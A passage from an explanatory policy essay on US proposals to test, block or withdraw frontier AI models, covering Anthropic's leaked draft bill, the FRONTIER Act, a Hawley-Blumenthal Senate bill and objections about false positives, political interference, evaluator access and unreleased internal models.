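In June 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory testing that could block or revoke a model's release. Anthropic later shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft leaked. Calvin objected that it would override important state laws and seemed to make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives.

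The FRONTIER Act would create licensed verification organisations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield support it and compare it with the outside checks on aircraft and drugs. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of verification. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI also backs the bill. Licensing would give a regulator some control over a careless verifier, but would not by itself give it the power to withdraw a dangerous model.

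A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would go further. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. A developer that took part and got a bad result would not automatically violate the ban. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

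Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find. The Belfer figures support her view, as does evidence from Gujarat, where plants cut pollution mainly when they expected the regulator to act.

#### Objections

A regulator will sometimes block a safe model. In the earlier example with a 10% false-pass rate, 270 of the 300 unsafe models would fail the test, but so would 35 of the 700 safe ones. About one in nine blocked models would be safe, and people would lose any benefits those models could have provided. This is a stronger argument for quick appeals and retests than against blocking, since without blocking, all 270 unsafe models in the example would be released.

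Political interference is a more serious worry. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at a US government centre for AI standards, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A government that controlled the testers could clear a favoured company's model or hold up a rival's. Fixed terms for the centre's leaders, published reasons for its decisions and a right to challenge them in court would reduce that danger but not remove it.

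Evaluators could also lose access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few companies. A developer would have much more reason to refuse access to an evaluator whose report could take its product off the market. An evaluator with that power therefore also needs the power to demand access.

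Customers may depend on a model by the time a regulator withdraws it. If a hospital uses it to sort urgent cases, switching it off overnight could hurt patients. A regulator could make the developer return to an earlier version, or stop new sales first, much as Mozilla planned to reject only new certificates from WoSign. It could act quickly against a model that runs on the developer's own computers. But if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall every copy, so the decision before release matters far more. A US regulator also cannot withdraw a model that a foreign company has published.

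A power over releases would also not cover models that developers never release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. Anthropic was already using the model in its own work, where it could affect the company's research and security. To cover such a model, the law would have to apply as soon as a developer starts using it internally, when outsiders may not know it exists.
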